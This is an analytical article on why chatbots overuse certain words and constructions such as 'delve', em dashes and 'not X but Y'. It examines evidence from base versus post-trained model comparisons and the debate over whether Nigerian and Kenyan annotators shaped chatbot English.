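Graphite added figures for Claude Opus 5.5 in an update on 1 October, shortly after Anthropic released the model. According to Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains*, em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, or about one in 67,000 words. Yet the number of tells fell only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. Opus 5.5 writes "this matters" 116 times as often as people do. Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite* reports that the model has also largely replaced "it's not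 X, it's Y" with "it's more than an X, it's a Y".

Druck told TechCrunch that the total number of tells stays about the same from version to version. That fits the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which has slightly more tells, about 3,700. It doesn't fit Claude over more versions, since Opus 5.5 has about a third fewer tells than Opus 4, which had 3,746.

The evidence for turnover is stronger. Only 45% of the tells that Graphite found in Sol or Astra appear in both models. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

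A total like 2,548 is hard to interpret, because two groups of human writers would also differ by a factor of two on many phrases, and a different threshold would give a different total. Graphite's comparison of whole vocabularies avoids the threshold. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of word frequencies that is zero when they are identical. The distance between Claude's vocabulary and that of human writing fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. ChatGPT's distance rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra, even though ChatGPT, like Claude, has nearly stopped using em dashes.

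### Corrective contrast

Counts of "not X but Y" differ more than counts of words do, partly because the construction is harder to find. Boggia compared how often it appears in short texts by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and in human writing in seven genres. The last column gives Boggia's index, on which 1 is the human rate.

| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Index |
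|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

On these figures, Claude overuses the construction in speeches and underuses it in informal answers. The smallest model, Haiku, used it in speeches at the human rate, so the excess came from the two larger models.

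The evidence is thin, as Boggia acknowledges. Only the results for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven tests. The human speeches are by people like Lincoln and Jefferson, so the comparison can't separate differences between people and models from differences between centuries.

False matches may matter even more. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the search against hand-labelled passages, 82% of its matches in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English search had the same error rates, the real rates in informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, and most of the apparent underuse would disappear. In speeches, the same adjustment would raise the index from 2.2 to about 11. These adjusted figures show how much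 the result depends on the search, but they aren't reliable estimates, since the error rates surely differ by language and genre.

*The Economist*'s comparison doesn't match Boggia's result for journalism. Hindustan Times reports that Claude and ChatGPT used "not X but Y" and similar devices more than the human writers did, whereas Boggia found that Claude used them at about the human rate. Boggia's human journalism came from Wikinews, whose short, volunteer-written news reports are very different from *The Economist*'s essays.

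A count of research papers is clearer because it covers several forms of the construction separately. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* compares 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026.

| Construction | 2019, per 1,000 words | 2026, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| "as opposed to" | 0.025 | 0.007 |
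| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |

"Rather than" became about seven times as common while its near-synonyms declined, so part of its increase came from replacing them. But the first three rows combined also more than tripled. "X, not Y" probably rose faster than "rather than", because well over half of its 2019 matches were false positives and almost none of its 2026 matches were. The notorious "not X but Y" rose only modestly.

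The same researchers asked OpenAI's models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the original authors. GPT-5.6 Sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times, and both used it in every paper, so this tic appeared much later than "delve".

Two of the researchers also labelled sentences as annoying or legitimate without knowing their source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses of "rather than" annoying, compared with about one in ten of the 2026 uses, though they seldom agreed on which ones were annoying. So most of the extra uses seemed acceptable when read individually, even to reviewers who had complained about the phrase.

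### One model, several verdicts

Counts for Claude Opus 5 vary widely with what researchers count and what they compare it with. In Graphite's articles, it used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, about the same as people. In conversations the same season on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it used 15.2, five times as many, according to IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026). Opus 5.5 used far fewer in both places (0.8 per 1,000 words on Arena), so both sources show a drop even though their levels differ. Changes measured within one kind of text are generally more reliable than a claim that a model uses some number of dashes.

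The comparison also depends on when the human text was written. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all used "rather than" significantly more often than the 2019 papers on which their versions were based. With source papers from 2026, none of the three did, because the human rate had risen nearly to Claude's. The likely reason is that chatbots had helped write many of the 2026 papers. A tic can therefore disappear from a comparison with contemporary prose even if the model hasn't changed.

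Even a perfect baseline wouldn't be enough to identify where a tic came from. The excess of "delves" in PubMed would look the same whether ChatGPT had learned the word from its pretraining corpus, from annotators' example answers or from a reward model. Em dashes declined too quickly between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 for changes in web text to explain it, so something in Anthropic's training or instructions must have changed. But the count would be equally low whether the company had filtered the corpus, rewritten the example answers or penalised dashes in the reward. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to look at the same model at different stages of its training.

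## Comparing models before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model and the finished chatbot built from it. The two share an architecture and a pretraining corpus, so a researcher can give each the first half of a human text, ask for the rest and count how often particular words appear. If the chatbot uses "intricate" far more often than the base model does, the difference must come from post-training or from how the researcher prompted them. The real second half of the text provides a human baseline on the same subject and in the same genre.

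### The words that Llama gained

Juzek and Ward made this comparison in 2025 with the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and asked each version to continue the first half of every abstract. They then used GPT-4o to remove stray commentary and loops of repeated sentences. This left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

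| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Instruct used "nuanced" roughly a hundred times, and Base used it only once or twice. Use of the word clearly rose, but the increase of more than 8,000% would have been drastically smaller if Base had used it a couple more times.

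"Radar" is noise, because several abstracts in the sample were about radar and Instruct repeated the word in its continuations while Base did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, probably made the list the same way. A significance test that treats every use of a word as independent evidence can easily give a misleading result when the word appears many times in a few texts.

Juzek and Ward collected 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by chatbots, and Instruct used 28 of them more than Base did. They also checked whether Instruct was overusing its words or correcting Base's underuse of them. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base. It used 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves, so for these words post-training moved Llama away from human usage.

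The method can find only what post-training added. If both versions overused a word equally, it wouldn't appear on the list.

### What Juzek and Ward tried to rule out

In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward looked for other explanations of ChatGPT's focal words. To test whether the training data explained them, they compared ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts with four collections of human text: PubMed abstracts, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news. ChatGPT used "delves" 183 times per million words, while the highest rate in any of the collections was 3.2. Of the 21 focal words, 17 were more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of the four collections, although the difference for "aligns" was small. The exceptions were "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing".

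This test is indirect because outsiders don't know what text OpenAI used, and it could include plenty of writing unlike these four collections. The later Llama experiment is a better test, at least for Llama, because the base model was trained on the actual corpus. In medical abstracts, Llama 3.2 Base used "underscore" less often than PubMed's human authors do, so its corpus evidently hadn't led it to overuse the word there.

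A change between two OpenAI models also makes the corpus an unlikely explanation. Juzek and Ward gave GPT-4o mini the same summaries they had given GPT-3.5. "Delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, and "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Human writing can't have changed that much between the two models, though OpenAI could have trained them on different parts of it. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened deliberately or that raters had begun to react against some of the words, but they don't rule out that their method produced the change.

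Testing architecture and algorithms properly would have required building a series of models that differed in one respect at a time, which the researchers couldn't afford. They instead used Llama 2, whose Base and Chat versions have the same architecture. They gave both versions the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how unexpected a text is for a model.

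| Text | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's versions | 1.633 | 0.886 |

All the text was more predictable to Chat than to Base, so the useful comparison is within each column. ChatGPT's versions were slightly less predictable than the human ones to Base, but considerably more predictable to Chat. Meta's post-training apparently moved Llama towards a style like ChatGPT's. Architecture alone can't explain the change, because Base and Chat have the same architecture.

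The result is weaker evidence about focal words in particular, since ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways. The effect is also smaller in later models. The Chat version of Llama 3 scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.174) as on ChatGPT's (1.165). In Llama 3.1, even the base model predicted ChatGPT's versions slightly better, perhaps because its training corpus already contained some chatbot prose.

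Juzek and Ward found no evidence for these causes, but they still suspect that training data and model design influence word choice.

### Grammar and overall style

Post-training also changes grammar. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) collected 12,000 human texts in six genres, from academic articles to film scripts. The study gave six models the first 500 words or so of each text and asked for 500 more. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The study then counted 66 linguistic features in every continuation.

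All four chatbot versions used present participial clauses, which are built on an "-ing" verb, at two to five times the human rate. One of GPT-4o's sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The chatbots also used nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o used passives that don't name an agent about half as often as people did. On each of these features, the Llama base models were closer to human writing than the chatbots were.

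Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie", "palpable" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as people did, in genres where readers would hardly expect them, even though the models had been instructed to match the style, tone and diction of the original text.

Llama had some of its habits before post-training. Every version of Llama 3, including the base models, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". The two OpenAI models did the opposite in both cases. Pretraining may therefore cause some of the differences in style between companies' models.

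Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with contemporary British texts. They scored each continuation on the linguist Douglas Biber's six scales of register, one of which runs from personal, interactive language to dense information. Of the models they tested in English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style. Its continuations differed from the real second halves by about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. The tuned version failed completely to match the style of some texts.

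They also included davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, because its training data probably contained no text from earlier chatbots. They compared it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which scientists value for being free of radioactive contamination. The model also imitated human style well and did best on a scale where most other models failed.

AI detectors, programs that try to identify machine-written text, show an even larger difference. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their chatbot versions by having both continue the same human-written openings in five genres. The comparison included only continuations within 20% of the human text's length, since length can affect a detector's result. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chatbots' texts and 9.2% of the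 base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

A low detector score doesn't prove that base models write like people, because a detector trained mainly on chatbot prose may not recognise other kinds of machine text. But base models seldom write in the style that detectors recognise, which is evidence about where the tics come from.

Base models also have peculiarities of their own. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, a simple classifier could tell Llama's base text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more flexible classifier that considered combinations of features did much better. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tested 13 models on 24 stylistic features. OLMo-1B, a small base model, differed significantly from human writing on 18 features, and the Instruct model of the same size differed on 22.

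Post-training changed the number of overused features much less than the size of the excess. Averaged over the features, the excess was 808% for the base model and 10,460% for the Instruct model. Headings account for most of the Instruct model's figure, because it put them in nearly every answer and they are rare in the human texts. The base model therefore already differed from human prose, and post-training made some of those differences much larger and added others.

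### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which step of post-training caused the difference. Meta doesn't publish the intermediate versions of Llama 3, but they are available for the open Olmo and Tulu models. Researchers can test these models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and sometimes after further reinforcement learning.

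Peng and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training to see how often they used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". They found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training both tend to make the pattern more frequent. This is the most direct evidence of how post-training affects a verbal tic, but it covers only one construction in one language.

Other stage-by-stage work measures how uniform the answers become, which is related to style but distinct from it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ran 96 prompts 20 times each at every stage and compared the answers with those of 105 other models. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little after that, and in Tulu 3 they moved the answers slightly away from those of the other models.

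Part of the first jump occurs because supervised fine-tuning also has to teach a base model to answer at all, which raises the count of matching answers regardless of taste.

The balance between stages can also change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how OLMo 2 models' choices narrowed as they wrote stories. It used the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

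| Model | Reduction from supervised fine-tuning | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect in the smaller model, and DPO did in the bigger one. In a separate set of openly released models, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the choices most, and DPO and a standard form of RLHF narrowed them further by similar amounts. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, but they give reason to doubt that the same stage is always responsible.

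Which training stage raised a word's frequency more can depend on whether the change is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a base model uses a word once per million words, the fine-tuned model 10 times and the finished chatbot 60 times. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the rate by 10 and DPO by only 6, yet DPO added 50 of the 59 extra uses. The ratio fits the theory of preference training, which describes multiplied odds, but the difference is closer to what readers notice. Because supervised fine-tuning comes first, it also gets the credit for any change that DPO would have made anyway.

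On present evidence, pre-training and post-training probably both contribute to the tics. The evidence still lacks English counts of "delve", "underscore" and the other words on Juzek and Ward's list at each stage of an open model's training.

### A stage is not a cause

Juzek and Ward consider learning from human preferences the most plausible source of the words that Llama gained. They acknowledge that Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, use software tools and behave safely, but argue that none of this training is known to cause overuse of particular words. The results from open models weaken that argument, because supervised fine-tuning changes a model's output a great deal before any preference data are used. Juzek and Ward's experiment with raters is further evidence that preferences play a role, but it isn't independent, because they used the differences between Base and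 Instruct to select the abstracts that the raters compared.

A change in vocabulary needn't reflect anyone's taste in prose, since it may come from safety training. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, GPT-4o used certain obscenities more than 100 times less often than people. A rule against offensive answers could easily produce that difference, even if the raters didn't mind swearing.

The prompts can create differences too. A chatbot given the first half of a text may try to summarise it or answer the questions in it, so Milička and colleagues had to instruct the chatbots to continue in the same style. Such instructions can alter the style considerably. When they gave GPT-3.5 the long hidden instructions that ChatgPT used at the time, it wrote more like newer OpenAI models than like itself under a short instruction. The model was the same, so training couldn't explain the change.

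Base models need help answering questions, so researchers usually show them a few sample questions and answers first. If the samples contain bullets, the model may copy them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tests for this by prompting base models with three examples, once with the lists and bold type intact and once with the formatting removed. If a base model makes lists only after seeing lists, that shows it can copy the format, but not that it prefers it.

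Both kinds of model also produce odd text that can skew word counts. Llama 3's Instruct models overused "continuation" because they sometimes wrote "Here is the continuation of the text". The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document.

Even a perfect comparison of stages could misidentify where a habit began, because developers train models on text from other chatbots. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning for the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million examples, some of which came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If Olmo starts to overuse "underscore" at that stage, it is imitating those examples, but the GPT models may have acquired the habit through OpenAI's preference training years earlier. Olmo's preference data have a similar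 problem, since GPT models judged some of the pairs.

The Olmo 3 family includes models that could help separate these influences. Its developers trained six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no example answers and no preference data. If those models also overused the focal words, the overuse can arise without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If they didn't, researchers could add example answers written only by people, then answers written only by chatbots, and see which led to the overuse.

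## Whether the vocabulary comes from the annotators' English

If chatbots get much of their vocabulary from post-training, the words they pick up may depend on who wrote and ranked the answers. This idea became popular after an argument about an email. In early April 2024, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted on X that he had noticed the word "delve" in a stranger's email about a project. He called the word "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT", according to Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT*. BusinessDay reported that the first post had more than 10 million views. Graham also claimed that people use certain words only when they are writing and "want to sound clever", according to TheCable.

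Many Nigerians replied that they used the word themselves, and one quoted by Inside Success Nigeria said that immigrants who had studied under the British system used it too. The author Elnathan John complained that colonised people had to speak English better than its owners, who now told them that nobody used "delve" in real life. Another user told Graham that Nigerians often say it when they address a formal gathering. Graham answered that formal language is usually a mistake in emails and essays, but that is advice about style and doesn't help establish whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email.

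Later that month, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in his *Guardian* column that ChatGPT's use of "delve" might be connected to the word's use in Nigeria. As the programmer Simon Willison summarises the argument in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, companies like OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. If the annotators there favour answers in the kind of English they know, the model will learn to favour it too.

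For Hern to be right, annotators in countries like Nigeria or Kenya must have written or ranked a large number of chatbot answers. The words chatbots overuse must also be more common in these annotators' formal English than in other kinds of English, and the annotators' choices must have changed the models' vocabulary.

The words could also come from regional English in the training data rather than from annotators. ayjay's *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* quotes an essay that points to the size of Nigeria's English-speaking population. Models train on nearly the whole internet, so some regional habits could spread to everything they write. If so, base models should already overuse the words, but Llama's base models mostly didn't.

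### What annotators in Africa did

The best-documented African work on ChatGPT was labelling harmful text, which is not the kind of work Hern's explanation depends on. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reports *TIME*'s investigation of Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers read passages and marked what they contained. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and all four workers *TIME* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

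OpenAI wanted the labels in order to train a detector for toxic text. The detector would check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and could remove toxic passages from later models' training data. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

A worker who marks a passage as hate speech doesn't express a preference between "delve" and "examine". Removing abusive text might make the remaining training data slightly more formal, but that effect wouldn't depend on where the workers learned English. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* makes a similar objection to Hern's idea, saying that the African workers mostly removed harmful content and didn't directly alter the models' wording.

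The *TIME* investigation leaves open whether OpenAI had other annotators in Africa, because OpenAI doesn't name its contractors and Perrigo couldn't establish whether it used other labelling firms. Juzek and Ward also found little public information about who ranked answers for RLHF.

Nigerians and Kenyans did annotation work. ITWeb lists Appen, Sama, Remotasks and Scale AI among the platforms active in Africa. But the tasks it describes in Kenya include labelling images and annotating medical scans, which wouldn't affect a chatbot's prose. There is no record of how many people in either country ranked answers, or for which models.

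### School English in Kenya and Nigeria

The claim about formal English has more support, at least from people who learned it. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang' (2025) recalls being asked to rewrite a proposal with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. He concedes that he and the chatbot both use balanced sentences, transitional phrases and the occasional em dash.

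Olang' traces his style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam, a forty-minute test that could decide which secondary school a child got into. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and return to it at the end. They filled exercise books with "wow words" and wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Teachers rewarded complex sentences and clear topic sentences. He describes this as the English of colonial administrators and headmasters, which Kenyan schools kept after independence because it had become a mark of education and class.

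Nigerian writers tell similar stories. Chukwudera, in *Artificial Intelligence, Neocolonialism, and the Politics of the English Language*, remembers that almost every class in primary and secondary school spent at least a week on vocabulary. Túbọ̀sún, in *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, suggests that Nigerians picked up "delve" from *Reader's Digest*, which many middle-class families read. The magazine had a regular column called "It Pays to Increase Your Word Power". He admits that this is conjecture, but says the magazine may also explain why Nigerians say "exorbitant" for "expensive", "interim" for "temporary" and "panacea" for "solution".

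These memories are good evidence that many Kenyans and Nigerians learned to value elaborate formal English, but weaker evidence about particular words. Of Túbọ̀sún's four examples, only "delve" is on Juzek and Ward's list of focal words. The words that Olang' says people mistake for signs of machine writing, such as "furthermore" and "consequently", aren't on it. A dialect includes many words, so the hypothesis needs to explain why ChatGPT's abstracts picked up "delve" but apparently not "panacea".

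Neither Olang' nor Túbọ̀sún thinks annotators are responsible for the vocabulary. Both point out that language models learn from books, academic papers and other formal writing. In their view, Kenyan pupils and chatbots write alike because they learned to write from similar texts.

### Comparing varieties of English

Juzek and Ward looked for the focal words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of comparable samples of English from different countries. They found no evidence that the words were especially common in any one variety and concluded that their initial analysis didn't support the Nigerian hypothesis.

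Most of the samples contain only about a million words, too few to compare rare words precisely. If a variety of English uses "delve" three times per million words, a million-word sample will usually contain between zero and six uses. Nigerians could use the word twice as often as Britons without the difference being detectable in the corpus.

The samples are large enough to rule out a very big difference, though. A variety that used "delves" anywhere near as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did, at 183 times per million words, would have stood out. So ChatGPT can't simply have copied how often its annotators use the word. At most, they gave it a mild preference that training then amplified, which the theory of preference training allows.

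### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) offers the most direct test of the annotators' influence. It compares two Meta models, Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between those releases, on 7 March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, an annotation platform run by Scale AI, whose customers include many developers of language models. Chooi reasons that Nigerians probably helped to train Llama 2 and probably did not help to train Llama 3.1. The study leaves out Llama 3 because Meta released it only about six weeks after the workers lost access, and Nigerians could still have contributed to it.

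Chooi gave the base and chat versions of both models the same two public sets of test questions and collected roughly 220,000 to 260,000 word pairs from each. A word pair, or bigram, is two consecutive words, so "it is not" contains "it is" and "is not". For Nigerian English, Chooi used the written part of the International Corpus of English's Nigerian sample, about 400,000 words. For American English, Chooi used the Corpus of Contemporary American English without its speech and television transcripts.

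The study measures how much two texts differ with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence that Graphite used to compare vocabularies. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each word pair in the two texts and $M$ is their average, the distance is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the KL penalty, here with logarithms to base 2. The distance has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when two texts have no word pairs in common. Suppose only two word pairs exist. If one text uses them in the proportion 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, the distance is 0.17. If the proportions are 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, it is 0.53.

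A model's distance from American English minus its distance from Nigerian English shows where it lies between the two. A higher figure means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
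| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models have the same figure, so pretraining doesn't seem to have given them different preferences between the two kinds of English. Post-training raised Llama 2's figure by 0.0033 and lowered Llama 3.1's by 0.0016, a difference of 0.0049. Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that post-training would have shifted both models equally if the same people had annotated for both. If that is right, the 0.0049 is the effect of the annotators.

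Post-training moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from Nigerian and American English. Llama 2 ended up 0.0033 further from Nigerian English and 0.0066 further from American English, so the movement towards Nigerian English that Chooi describes is only relative. Llama 3.1, which Chooi describes as moving away from Nigerian English, moved slightly further from it than from American English.

These shifts are tiny compared with the distances themselves, and Chooi gives no margin of error for them. Running the same models on different questions, or randomly splitting the existing answers and repeating the calculation, would indicate whether 0.0049 is more than noise.

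### The contractions

Chooi also looked for the word pairs that contributed most to the pattern. Each pair's score is the product of two differences: how much more common the pair is in the Nigerian text than in the American text, and how much more post-training raised its share in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1.

The word pairs that link Llama 2 Chat with Nigerian English include "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". Those that link Llama 3.1 Instruct with American English include "it's a", "it's not", "I was" and "and then". The difference in contractions fits what linguists have written about Nigeria, where most people learn English at school and a formal register is a sign of education. Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English.

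Chooi considers two objections. One is that younger Nigerians may not avoid contractions, since a survey at a Nigerian university found that 87% of students used them in writing. Chooi replies that the existence of such a survey suggests contractions still carry a stigma there. The other is that post-training might make any model more formal. Chooi answers that Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions while Llama 2 moved away from them, so a general shift towards formality can't explain both.

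However, Meta may have wanted a friendlier chatbot in 2024 than in 2023. An instruction to sound conversational would produce more contractions whatever country the annotators came from.

The result may also depend on the kind of text in each corpus. "I was", "and then" and "like a" are typical of stories, while "such as", "should be" and "by the" are typical of explanations. If the American corpus contains more storytelling than the Nigerian one, a chatbot that explains things dryly will look more like the Nigerian text. Chooi acknowledges that differences in subject and genre might account for the result, and found no pair of corpora that would remove the problem. The two base models give some reason to worry about this, because both are closer to the Nigerian text than to the American text even though they were trained mostly on American-dominated web pages.

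### "Delve" in Chooi's counts

Chooi's data include "delve", the word that started the argument. The counts below are of word pairs containing "delve" or a form such as "delved". Most uses count twice, since "to delve into" contains both "to delve" and "delve into".

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All word pairs | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
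| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The Nigerian rate is about four times the American one, as Graham's critics would expect. But the five pairs probably represent only about three uses of the word, which could all have come from a single essay by someone who likes the word.

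Post-training multiplied Llama 2's rate by eight and Llama 3.1's by six. The difference is too uncertain to attribute to Nigerian annotators, and Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from it. One more pair from the Llama 2 base model would have cut Llama 2's increase from eightfold to fourfold. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Llama 2's increase to Llama 3.1's at about 0.1 to 18. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the two halves of "to delve into" as separate evidence.

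In absolute terms, the later model used "delve" more, although Nigerians had lost access to Remotasks before its release. Llama 3.1 Instruct had 49 pairs per million (12 pairs), and Llama 2 Chat had 31 (7 pairs). The difference could easily be chance, but it isn't the fall we would expect if Hern's explanation were right. Juzek and Ward's experiment with Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, adds to the doubt, because the Instruct version still used "nuanced" and "underscore" far more than the base version did.

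The hypothesis could still be right, because Meta may have kept using preference data from before the closure, or example answers from chatbots that already had the habit. In either case, the closure of Remotasks would be a poor test, because a change of annotators would have little immediate effect on a model.

### What else changed between the two Llamas

Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI for Llama 2 but doesn't document it. Part of the evidence is that Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, almost two years after Llama 2 came out. Even if Meta was a customer in 2023, Nigerians may not have worked on its orders, since Scale AI had annotators in other countries.

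The closure also affected Kenya and Pakistan. If the loss of annotators did change Llama's style, the loss of the Kenyans might have been the cause, and their English may resemble the Nigerian sample for the reasons Olang' gives.

The models differ in other ways. Chooi points out that Meta may have chosen different example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The Llama 2 models in the study also have 13 billion parameters, while the Llama 3.1 models have 8 billion. Chooi suggests that the 7-billion version of Llama 2 would have been a fairer match.

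The base models add some noise because they didn't always answer the questions. When asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, the Llama 2 base model described what such a post should contain, while the chat version wrote one. Part of the measured effect of post-training is therefore the difference between describing a task and attempting it.

Repeating the comparison with Kenyan and Philippine English would be a useful next step. Both countries have many annotators, but the closure affected only Kenya. If Chooi is right, post-training should have moved Llama 3.1 away from Kenyan English and left its distance from Philippine English about the same. A cleaner experiment would be to train one base model on a set of example answers, then train separate copies of it on the preferences of annotators from different countries.

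### A variety that nobody speaks

Even if the annotators influenced Llama 2, it didn't end up writing Nigerian English. Chooi suggests its English may be a variety of its own, produced by pretraining on mostly American web text and then post-training on the judgements of Nigerian speakers.

Preference training could give a chatbot American spelling and idiom together with the formality of a Kenyan exam essay, because annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both answers spell "color" the American way, an annotator who would write "colour" can't choose that spelling, but if one answer is chatty and the other formal, the annotator can choose the formal one. Training on many such choices could then make the chatbot more formal without changing its spelling. No community of people writes with that mixture, so readers in Lagos and Chicago might both find it slightly odd.

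This would explain why a search failed to find one human variety of English in which all the focal words are common. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since almost any combination of features could count as a mixture. One test would be to count words that are common in Nigerian English but have little to do with formality. The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* gives as examples "whilst", "amongst" and "kindly" (where an American would write "please"). If post-training made a model use these words more, the annotators' dialect would be a better explanation than a general preference for formal prose.

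Chooi's distances don't fit a simple blend of Nigerian and American English very well. The Nigerian and American texts are 0.66 apart. An even mixture of the two would be less than 0.66 from each, but both chat models are more than 0.66 from both. Some of that distance must come from the subjects of the questions and from habits that chatbots share wherever their annotators live. Llama 2 Chat and Llama 3.1 Instruct are 0.60 apart, closer than any other pair in the comparison. If Nigerian annotators influenced one of them, the effect is small compared with what the two models have in common.

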